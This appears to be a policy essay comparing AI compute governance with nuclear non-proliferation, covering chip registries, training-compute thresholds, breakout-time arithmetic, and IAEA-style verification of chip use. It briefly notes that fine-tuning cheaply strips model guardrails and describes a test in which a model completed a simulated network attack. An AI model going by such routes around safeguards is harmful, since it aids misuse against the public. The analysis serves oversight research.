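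A register of chip owners may not show who is using the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The register would therefore mostly list cloud companies, and a regulator would also need their customer records to identify the users.

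Chips also go out of date, while uranium-235 remains usable for as long as any treaty is likely to last. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years. Older chips stay in use for other work, and an owner could still combine many of them. A registry would therefore have to track them long after the leading companies had moved on to newer chips.

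*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares chip registries with nuclear material accounting, and monitoring a data center's electricity use with environmental sampling, in which inspectors look for traces of nuclear material. Both comparisons are loose. A chip registry is closer to a list of centrifuges than to an account of uranium. Traces of enriched uranium can reveal what a plant has made, but a data center's high electricity use could come from training a model or, as Ansari acknowledges, from simulating the climate.

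Manufacturers could build chips that a regulator can switch off remotely, whereas the IAEA has no such power over a reactor. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this, because the few countries that produce them, above all the United States, would control the switch.

### The four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

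A large AI data center can be detected by its size and power demand. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Nuclear material is detectable mainly through its radiation, which chips do not emit. Inspectors have still missed secret nuclear plants, and a government could hide a data center too, perhaps underground or inside another industrial site. Sastry and colleagues, however, knew of no AI supercomputer hidden in this way.

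AI chips are excludable, which means their owner can stop others from using them, for example by refusing to rent them out or by disconnecting a customer. While one customer is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it, but any number of people can use the same algorithm. The nuclear counterparts to chips are enriched uranium and plutonium, which few countries can make.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that chips are much harder to keep from other countries than nuclear materials are. They say other countries can eventually learn to make advanced chips, and better algorithms can reduce the need for them, whereas nuclear technology depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials".

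This overstates the scarcity of uranium, which is common. Most countries lack the ability to enrich it, though a determined government can acquire that ability. The point about algorithms is stronger. A better centrifuge makes enrichment cheaper, but the bomb still needs a substantial amount of enriched uranium, whereas a better algorithm reduces the amount of computing a given model needs.

Both uranium and compute are easy to quantify. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and regulators can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. But the measurements are much harder to interpret for AI because, as Scher and colleagues concede, nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model, whereas physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb requires.

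The clearest advantage of compute is its concentrated supply. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, tries to control dual-use products, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in making an AI chip depend on a single company.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute as high on all four properties, but a trained model as low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability. This differs greatly from the nuclear chain, where inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium because it is both dangerous and easy to measure. In AI, the dangerous product is a file, so controls have to apply earlier, to the chips. These controls are more difficult because chips have many uses.

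### Electricity users and chip users

Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity is useful for almost everything, but governments can keep uranium out of bombs without knowing how people use the electricity. IAEA inspectors monitor enrichment plants, fuel factories and reactors, but not the households that use the power.

Chips are a general-purpose technology, so inspectors have no similar point at which they can stop. The same machines run both dangerous and harmless computations. To find the dangerous ones, a regulator has to learn something about the harmless ones too, and therefore about the people and companies that requested them.

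This objection applies mainly to strict control of the world's chip supply, and leaves room for milder measures such as export licences and identity checks on large customers. Nobody has found a technical method that picks out only the dangerous computations while protecting everyone else's privacy. Whoever ran a strict system would also have great power over the economy, and could abuse it. Proponents of controls share some of this concern. Ansari notes that Sastry and colleagues warn about oppressive governments misusing chip registries.

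The comparison with electricity also fails because what an AI company delivers to its customers can itself be dangerous. A model's answer may contain working code for a cyberattack, whereas nobody can turn electricity from the grid back into uranium. The American order of June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models responded to this kind of worry by restricting users directly. It applied to models rather than chips, but a government that controlled chips for the same reason would also care who used them.

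Horowitz and Kahn also begin with AI's generality. They point out that nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy and that the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. AI, in their view, is not a weapon, and most of its uses will be commercial or, within armed forces, for tasks such as supporting decisions. They doubt that nuclear-style controls would stop AI from spreading, and they fear that the attempt would take time away from more practical rules. The privacy objection, by contrast, is most serious if strict controls work.

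They would rather build on institutions that already set standards for particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. That makes sense for an AI system that reads medical scans or helps fly a plane. It is less helpful for a general-purpose model that can also find ways to break into other people's computers, because that danger is not confined to one industry.

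Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude first nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. AI controls therefore lack the definite event that nuclear controls aim to prevent. Horowitz and Kahn allow one possible exception, a breakthrough to superintelligence that gives its creator a lasting advantage. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is mainly about that exception, so much of the disagreement is about how likely superintelligence is and how soon it might arrive.

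Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes the broadest version of the objection. Ansari reports that Mueller regards AI compute as "just distributed computing". Mueller argues that a government could regulate something so general only by taking complete control of the infrastructure that links computers, which he calls unrealistic at best. The argument is persuasive against a plan to govern all computing, but few proposals go that far.

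### How much would a narrow rule cover?

Sastry and colleagues reply that governments can exempt consumer hardware and ordinary chips, including those in phones and cars, and apply rules only to large clusters of AI chips. They estimate that AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, had a similarly narrow scope. Companies had to report clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips at the speed Sastry and colleagues give. The order also called for identity checks on foreign customers who rented enough computing to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That much computing would have cost at least $100 million in early 2024, far beyond the means of an individual or a university laboratory.

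AI chips are still a minority of advanced chips, though an expensive one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of the world's most advanced chip production in 2025. This estimate counts wafers, the discs of silicon from which chips are cut, so it does not mean that the share has grown from 1% to 12% since 2022. By value, the share may become much larger. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, describes an industry forecast that annual sales of chips for AI data centers could reach $1.2 trillion by 2028, more than the sales of all chips in 2025. A rule that covers very few chips could therefore affect a large part of the industry's income.

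Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave own a significant part of the rest. The American government could learn about most of the world's AI compute by requiring reports from five domestic companies. That looks manageable next to the work of the IAEA, which monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

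The users of AI compute are much more varied than its owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Other uses included recommending posts on social media, running models whose weights are public, and research in biology and robotics. Around half of Meta's AI compute went to recommendations in mid-2025.

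Even the leading developers use much of their compute to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to run its products. If the other four leading developers did the same, research and training at all five used less than a quarter of the world's AI compute. A narrow rule would therefore cover few machines and few owners, but most of the work on those machines would not be frontier model development.

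How much this matters depends on what the rule requires. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they charge for it. Ansari describes a proposal for them to compare these records with a threshold without looking at the customer's data or code. This would place almost no burden on ordinary users. But the records would show only how much computing a customer had done, so a regulator who wanted to know its purpose would have to ask for more information.

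The burden also depends on how small a cluster the rule covers. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the European think tank CFG, suggests that treating every AI chip as dual-use may be an overreaction, and notes that several American universities have announced research clusters of 100 to 300 H100s. The 2023 executive order would not have covered these clusters, but the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would, because its limit is 16 chips.

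A narrow rule may have to become broader over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to keep the same capability under control. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Their treaty would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, which is itself a serious burden.

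Sastry and colleagues are less worried about this trend because they expect the most capable models to keep needing the largest clusters. A narrow rule could then still cover each new generation, even as older capabilities spread. This would give governments time to prepare defences, but it would not keep a dangerous capability scarce the way nuclear controls try to keep bomb material scarce.

Developers may also be able to avoid large clusters by spreading training over many sites. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues judged it technically infeasible to train on a massively decentralised network of gaming chips. Ansari cites later research in which large-scale training needs only about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity between chips. If developers did spread training across sites, a regulator would have to add up a customer's use across several companies and countries, which requires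 more information about more customers.

A rule limited to training could leave most people unaffected, because asking a chatbot a question does not train a model. But Scher and colleagues accept that such a rule is not enough once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe when run. Governments would then also have to control inference, the running of trained models, by more invasive means. Those controls would apply to machines that serve about a billion people at OpenAI alone. Ansari also finds that the distinction between training and inference is becoming a less reliable basis for rules, because developers can now make a model more capable by giving it more computing while it runs.

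## Is there a line in computing like the one between reactor fuel and bomb fuel?

Some AI rules apply only above a certain number of training operations, much as nuclear rules become stricter when uranium reaches 20% uranium-235. Whether the AI threshold can serve the same purpose depends on what the nuclear threshold marks, and experts contradict each other on this. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and that AI does not. They point out that a power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. The theory of distinguishability, however, classes nuclear technology among those whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart.

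The two descriptions are compatible because they apply to different things. Klyman and Piliero's line holds for the material, since reactor fuel enriched to 4% cannot explode like a bomb. It also holds for countries that buy their fuel abroad. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which the partners receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. A partner that built an enrichment plant would visibly break its arrangement.

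By contrast, a country that already has an enrichment plant faces no technical barriers to enriching uranium to weapons grade, only legal prohibitions, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Uranium Enrichment*. The line between reactor fuel and bomb fuel is therefore the grade of the material, and one plant can produce either grade.

Klyman and Piliero go too far when they call bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing "unique to bomb-making". Some very highly enriched uranium has research and medical uses, as WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026) notes. Reprocessed plutonium can go back into reactors, according to physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026).

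American planners looked for such a line in 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a proposal for international control of atomic energy, would have given an international agency a monopoly on "dangerous" activities and left "safe" ones to countries and companies. An activity was dangerous if its plant could help make a bomb, either as built or after "subtle alterations". Every enrichment plant was therefore dangerous, whatever grade of uranium it produced. Small research reactors were safe if their fuel contained a denaturant, a substance that makes it unsuitable for a bomb. The planners thought that removing the denaturant would take a large plant and a lot of skill. But they did not expect the line between safe and dangerous to "stay fixed", and they wanted the agency to keep re-examining it.

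### Most of the work comes before the line

Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Reactor fuel enriched to 5% uranium-235 has 19, and bomb material enriched to 90% has one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already removed about 121 of every 140 uranium-238 atoms.

Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. The idea goes back to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 gave each mixture of isotopes a value, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*. If x is the share of uranium-235, the value of one kilogram is:

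V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture and rises towards either pure isotope. Separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

S = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed. Suppose a plant makes 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 from natural uranium, which contains 0.711%, and leaves 0.3% in the waste. It needs 218.2 kilograms of feed, of which 217.2 kilograms become waste. The three terms come to 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 units.

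Now suppose the plant makes reactor fuel first. One kilogram at 5% takes 7.2 units, and the plant needs 19.1 kilograms of it to make 1 kilogram at 90%. It has then spent 137 of the 193 units before the uranium passes 5%. The same calculation for other grades gives:

| Grade reached | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | Units already spent | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 | 0 | 0% |
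| 5% (reactor fuel) | 19.1 | 137 | 71% |
| 20% (highly enriched) | 4.6 | 174 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 188 | 98% |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 1 | 193 | 100% |

The share at 5% depends on what the plant does with its waste. If the second stage stops when its waste falls to 0.711%, the plant can feed that waste back in as natural uranium. The total is still 193 units, but about 150 now come before 5%. Published figures are close to the table. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) puts 70% of the effort before 5%, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts about 90% before 20%.

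### Breakout time

Breakout time is the separative work still needed for one bomb, divided by the work a plant can do in a day. Holdren estimates that a large power reactor needs 20,000 kilograms of 5% fuel a year. Enriching that much takes about 146,000 units of separative work, or a year of continuous running by some 2,900 modern centrifuges. A simple gun-type bomb needs about 50 kilograms of uranium at 93%, which takes only about 10,000 units. An implosion bomb is harder to design but needs about half as much uranium. The centrifuges that supply one power reactor could therefore enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year.

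At that rate, the plant would need about 13 days to make 25 kilograms of bomb material from natural uranium, or about 4 days if it started with fuel enriched to 5%. Starting with fuel would take about 490 kilograms of it, which the reactor would otherwise consume in nine days. These times are theoretical minimums because they leave out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and build the weapon.

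Older machines are much slower. NTI gives the example of nearly 6,000 early centrifuges, which could make about 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, or 180 kilograms from uranium already enriched to 3.5%. At those rates, producing enough for a bomb that uses 25 kilograms would take about seven and a half months starting from natural uranium, or about seven weeks starting from the enriched uranium.

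Iran had enriched uranium well beyond reactor grade before Israel and the United States bombed its plants in June 2025. According to Holdren, it had about 440 kilograms at 60%, which had taken some 55,000 units of enrichment work to produce. Another 1,500 units would have brought all of it to 93%, enough for 11 to 14 bombs. Iran's centrifuges could do at least 60,000 units a year, so in theory this would have taken about nine days. The same centrifuges might have done less than half the work needed to supply Iran's only power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel.

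A breakout estimate is only as reliable as the information about the stockpile and the machines. After the strikes, Iran Watch estimated that Iran might need less than a month once it had set up new sites, or several years if it could recover little of its material and equipment. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant the day before the bombing began, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day.

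Breakout time also describes a route that states rarely take, which is to misuse a plant that inspectors already know about. All six countries found to have broken their NPT obligations with illicit nuclear activities used secret facilities, which NTI calls "sneaking out". The estimate is most useful for showing how much warning inspectors would have if a state did misuse a known plant.

### How long would a large training run take?

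The computing counterpart is the shortest time a cluster's owner would need to complete a training run of a given size. It equals the number of operations in the run divided by the cluster's useful speed, which depends on the number of chips, the speed of each chip and utilisation. Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice, and it is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

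An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 such chips perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations per second, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 10,000 chips it takes 289 days.

The B200, a later Nvidia chip, is about 2.25 times as fast at the arithmetic developers commonly use for training. The table also includes a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about the size Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok 4's training run is one of the largest with a public estimate.

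| Cluster, at 40% utilisation | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 289 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 145 days |
| 10,000 B200s | 13 days | 129 days | 21 months |
| 100,000 B200s | 1.3 days | 13 days | 64 days |

A company that uses its cluster to serve customers only has to change the software and load the data to start such a training run, because training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large grids of numbers. If it switched all its chips, its customers would lose service and outsiders would notice, but it could switch some of the chips and blame the slower service on high demand.

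Networking is a partial exception. Training a large model requires fast links between far more chips than running one does. A site built purely for inference could have slower links, which would make it inefficient for training large models. Sastry and colleagues discuss physically limiting the connections between chips as one policy option. This would create a visible difference between data centers for training and those for inference, whereas enrichment plants for reactor fuel and bomb fuel have no such difference. But Ansari's evidence that training can work with much less communication suggests that the difference may not last.

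The comparison with breakout time is weakest in what the threshold means. Twenty-five kilograms of 93% enriched uranium is enough for a bomb, but 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a somewhat arbitrary threshold. A cluster that reaches it has produced a large model, which may or may not be able to do anything dangerous.

### Is a general model like low-enriched uranium?

Developers usually pretrain a model on a very large and varied collection of data, then train it further for particular tasks. Pretraining resembles low enrichment because each comes early, takes most of the total effort, and serves peaceful and harmful purposes equally well. This comparison is an inference rather than an established finding.

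Suppose pretraining a model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and fine-tuning it to attack computer networks takes another 1%, or 10<sup>24</sup>. The 1% is an assumption, although fine-tuning typically takes far less computing than pretraining. A group with 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to do the pretraining. If it already had the pretrained model, it could do the fine-tuning in 29 days. Almost all the computing would be done before anything distinguished the dangerous project from a commercial one.

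Low-enriched uranium seems safer to leave in circulation than a general model. Fuel enriched to 5% cannot explode however its owner uses it, whereas a general model may already be able to help with an attack. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists design drugs and could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. Such a system has no separate "mode", in their phrase, for harmful use.

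Developers' guardrails on their models are the closest equivalent to the denaturing that the planners of 1946 had in mind. Both are meant to block the harmful use while leaving the peaceful one available. But separating denatured uranium requires an industrial plant, while fine-tuning can remove guardrails easily and inexpensively, according to Klyman and Piliero. This is a serious weakness for models with public weights. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse to let customers fine-tune the model or can check what they are doing.

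Sastry and colleagues also contrast model weights with weapon designs. A bomb design can be copied, but a state that obtains one still has to produce the uranium or plutonium. Someone who obtains a model's weights already has the result of the expensive step and can skip most of the computing. They see no obvious nuclear parallel to this, and conclude that governments should act before the most capable weights become widely available.

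### Operations measure effort, not danger

The nuclear system has separate measures of effort and danger. Separative work measures effort, and the total cost of an enrichment task is directly proportional to it, according to notes from MIT. The enrichment grade measures danger, because a bomb needs less material when the grade is higher. In computing, a count of training operations corresponds to separative work, but nothing yet corresponds to the grade.

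A limit on separative work would be a poor way to prevent nuclear weapons. By Holdren's figures, a limit of 20,000 units a year would rule out fuel for a large power station, which needs 146,000, but allow enough enrichment for two gun-type bombs or about four implosion bombs. Regulators avoid this problem because they can check how enriched the uranium is. A limit on the number of operations used to train a model could fail in the same way, by covering a very large harmless model and missing a small one trained specifically to design toxins.

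The analogy somewhat understates the usefulness of compute thresholds. More separative work may only produce more fuel of the same grade, whereas more training usually makes a general-purpose model better at many things, including harmful ones. The number of training operations is therefore a reasonable basis for a first estimate of a general model's abilities. It is also available before training starts, when nobody can test the model. Regulators can use it to decide which models to examine, provided they do not use it as a substitute for the examination.

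The 20% line for uranium is not perfectly sharp either. Holdren notes that an explosive becomes theoretically possible at about that concentration, but it would take so much material that it would hardly be practical. Some advanced reactors work best with fuel just below 20%, which leaves little room between a civilian product and the legal category of highly enriched uranium. Still, the line follows from how neutrons behave in uranium, which no laboratory can change, while a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations has no such physical basis.

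Current laws mostly treat a compute threshold as a first guess at which models are risky. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it.

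California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and includes later fine-tuning in the count. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and taking effect in January 2027, also uses 10<sup>26</sup>. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the European threshold in three days and the American ones in 29.

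None of these laws forbids a company to train a model above the threshold. If a harmless model exceeds it, the main burden is testing and paperwork. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the same cluster would pass in seven hours. An error there would be much more serious, because the ban would also stop useful models. It is more important for a threshold to measure danger accurately when the consequences of crossing it are harsher.

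### Better algorithms and smaller enrichment plants

A threshold based on effort also becomes less effective as developers learn to get the same result with less effort. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train now would take fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over two years. It would then fall below both American thresholds and the European one, with the same capabilities. Training it on 10,000 H100s would take less than a month, down from 289 days.

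Nuclear engineers have also become more efficient, reducing the electricity and space that each unit of separative work requires. They have not reduced the amount of work itself, which, as Holdren explains, depends only on the concentrations in the feed, product and waste. For most of the Cold War, plants used gaseous diffusion, which pushed uranium gas through barriers and required huge buildings and immense amounts of electricity. Centrifuges replaced it, and NTI says that a secret centrifuge plant could be small and underground, and therefore very difficult to detect from a distance.

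Laser enrichment could shrink the plant again. According to Acton, the United States Enrichment Corporation dropped the American government's laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion, and gave up on the Australian Silex process in 2003 because of the cost. General Electric then took on Silex, and its joint venture with Hitachi applied in 2009 for a licence to build a commercial plant. As of 2025, NTI still described laser enrichment as commercially unproven.

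Acton worries that a laser enrichment plant would be easier to hide, and that commercial success could encourage other countries to develop their own lasers, even if the company kept its secrets. The public would gain little, because enrichment typically accounts for no more than 5% of the cost of electricity.

A laser enrichment plant would still have to produce the same 25 kilograms or so of highly enriched uranium, and inspectors who found it could still measure the grade. Better bomb designs reduce the amount of material needed, but Holdren's two examples differ by only a factor of two. A better algorithm makes a data center easier to hide, just as lasers make an enrichment plant easier to hide, but it also makes the legal threshold out of date.

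Regulators can respond by changing the threshold. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year, because they can become too strict or too loose. They compare this with the American programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which by law must review its list at least every two years. California's law requires the state's technology department to reconsider its definitions annually from 2027. Reviews keep a threshold focused on the newest and largest models. They are less useful for controlling older capabilities, because lowering the threshold to cover those would also cover more and more ordinary users.

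### Adding capability after training

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it do more computing when it runs. It may work through a problem at greater length, or make many attempts and keep the best. This extra computing does not count towards a limit on training operations.

In the British and American test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten more would give a 65% chance of at least one success, and thirty would give 96%. A real attacker might not get that many, since a failed attempt can alert the victim. But making more attempts would require only more chips or more time, without any further training of the model.

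Plutonium is a loose parallel. Ordinary reactors produce it, so a limit on enrichment alone would miss one of the two routes to a bomb. Nuclear inspectors therefore monitor spent fuel as well, and they have a second chance to intervene because extracting the plutonium requires a reprocessing plant. AI models can reason for longer or make repeated attempts on the kind of machines that already serve customers, with no equivalent of a reprocessing plant.

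A threshold could in principle also count the operations used to run a model. But a popular chatbot would accumulate a huge total from millions of short, harmless conversations, while one dangerous project might use very little. A regulator would therefore have to count the computing used for a single task, and it is unclear how much anyone could check without reading what customers are doing.

### A first bomb and a better model

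Even an accurate threshold would be less useful if nothing important happened when a country crossed it. Horowitz and Kahn contrast the immediate effect of a first bomb with the gradual gains from better AI, and they group AI with machine guns, aircraft carriers and electricity.

The contrast holds for finished weapons, but countries approach a bomb gradually. Horowitz and Kahn cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as evidence of how much a first weapon matters. Yet Iran had no weapon when its enemies attacked, so they were responding to its growing stockpile and rising enrichment level. Holdren adds that uranium enriched to 60% could already make a bomb, though in a relatively simple implosion design it would have about a quarter of the explosive power of the same mass at 93%.

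AI can improve gradually overall but suddenly at a particular task. A model that finds 40% of the flaws in a program may be only slightly better than one that finds 35%, but the difference could be decisive if the extra flaws include one that lets an attacker into a power company's network. The strategic value of AI may therefore rise in many small steps, at points that nobody can predict from the number of computing operations.

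Klyman and Piliero add that the advantages of AI "don't plateau". A nuclear power that can already destroy its enemy gains relatively little from another hundred warheads, which helps make a limit on numbers acceptable. If better AI keeps bringing advantages, a country has more reason to resist any fixed limit, and its rivals have more reason to suspect it of exceeding one. This favours setting a threshold above which a country or company must report a run, rather than one above which runs are forbidden.

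Horowitz and Kahn allow an exception for superintelligence, and Daley also thinks a large enough lead could prove decisive. In that case AI would have something like a first bomb, and a limit on training could aim to prevent a specific event. But nobody knows how many operations such a system would take, or whether it would come from a single large training run.

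## Could inspectors check how chips are used without learning too much?

A government is unlikely to limit its own country's training runs unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same. This became a practical concern in 2026, as more people called for slower AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that controlling AI requires time more than chips, energy or money, and that the United States and China could help create that time. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

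Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. To know what the other is doing with its chips, each country would also need verification, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of inspectors verifying that a set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones. The IAEA has checked comparable claims about uranium and plutonium for more than fifty years.

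### How the IAEA checks a declared site

According to Baker's 2023 study, a country first tells the IAEA which of its facilities hold nuclear material, except for mines, mills and some waste sites, and submits information on their design. Inspectors compare the floor plans with the building during and after construction, which makes it harder to add a hidden room. The operator keeps accounts of the material in each area of the plant, and the country reports them to the IAEA.

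Inspectors then visit to check whether the accounts are true. They count containers, tip some to test their weight, use radiation detectors and take samples for a laboratory. They leave seals and cameras in place between visits so that they don't have to measure the same material again. If a seal is intact and the camera recorded nobody opening the container, the earlier measurement still stands. The seals are hard to counterfeit, so an operator can't easily break one and replace it with a copy.

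A country could divert a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. Quick, rough checks of many containers should reveal the first. Detecting the second requires precise measurements, which take longer, so inspectors make them on a random sample. If a tenth of the containers in a large store are missing material, precise checks of 22 have a 90% chance of including at least one that is, and checks of 29 have a 95% chance. The IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95% for the most sensitive material.

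The IAEA also has to decide how large a theft it must detect, and how soon. Its unit of size is the "significant quantity". As James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains, this is roughly the amount from which nobody can rule out making a bomb, allowing for losses during processing. The time depends on how long a country would need to turn the stolen material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives these figures:

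| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | Same as for the metal | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

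The uranium figures count only the uranium-235. At the reactor grade of 5%, 1,500 kilograms of uranium contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity. A large reactor's annual fuel of 20,000 kilograms therefore contains about 13 significant quantities.

The IAEA typically inspects material every one, three or twelve months, depending on its type, and adds some visits at random times. Baker notes two criticisms: modern plants can enrich uranium much faster than plants could when the IAEA chose these intervals, and some experts think a bomb needs only an eighth to a half of a significant quantity.

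An AI treaty would need the same two numbers, but existing proposals differ much more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap the size of a training run. The caps range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a factor of 1,000. The time allowed for detection would have to be short. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can complete 10<sup>25</sup> operations in three days, so an inspector who came once a month would usually arrive too late to stop a run of that size.

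### The sites nobody declared

Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, which began in the early 1970s. Countries that wanted a bomb built other sites instead. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all had secret facilities that inspections of their declared sites did not reveal. The IAEA also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea.

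The older system was never designed to find secret plants. Many governments would have refused to let inspectors go wherever they liked. Experts whom Baker cites also think the negotiators doubted that most countries could build a complete fuel cycle on their own, and expected national intelligence agencies to find any secret plants. Iraq proved these assumptions wrong. It hid part of its weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and other countries learned how close it had come to building a nuclear weapon only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

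The IAEA responded by using powers it had neglected and by drafting the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that countries can choose to adopt. Those that do must also report activities such as making centrifuges, and must give inspectors access to nearly any location, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and have a laboratory check the cloth for particles of nuclear material. At three suspected sites in Iran, this environmental sampling found particles of man-made uranium that Iran struggled to explain.

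This stronger system has had no known major failure, but its record is thin. Baker knows of only one country, Iran, that has pursued a weapon under an Additional Protocol, and of none that has tried to build a secret fuel plant under one. Inspectors also still depend on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements in force.

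### What each tool could establish about chips

Inspectors of AI would have no radiation to measure or particles to sample. If the operator deletes the records, an inspector who comes later will find very little. Evidence has to come from counting the hardware, observing the building from outside or recording the computation as it happens.

Ansari assessed 20 hardware tools in April 2026 and rated how close each was to use. The table lists the main ones, with ratings adjusted where later evidence is available.

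| Tool | What it can establish | Readiness in 2026 | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips there are and who holds them | Technically close, but nobody has authority to run it | Inventory of nuclear material |
| Location check | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Demonstrated on H100s | Rules on where missiles may be kept |
| On-site count | That the declared chips are present | Ready | Counting and weighing containers |
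| Satellite images and power records | That a large data center exists | Ready for sites above about 10 megawatts | Satellite searches for secret plants |
| On-chip attestation | How much computing a chip has done, or what it ran | Several years away | Sealed instruments left inside a plant |
| Workload classification | Whether a job resembles training | Ready where the operator cooperates | Quick radiation checks |
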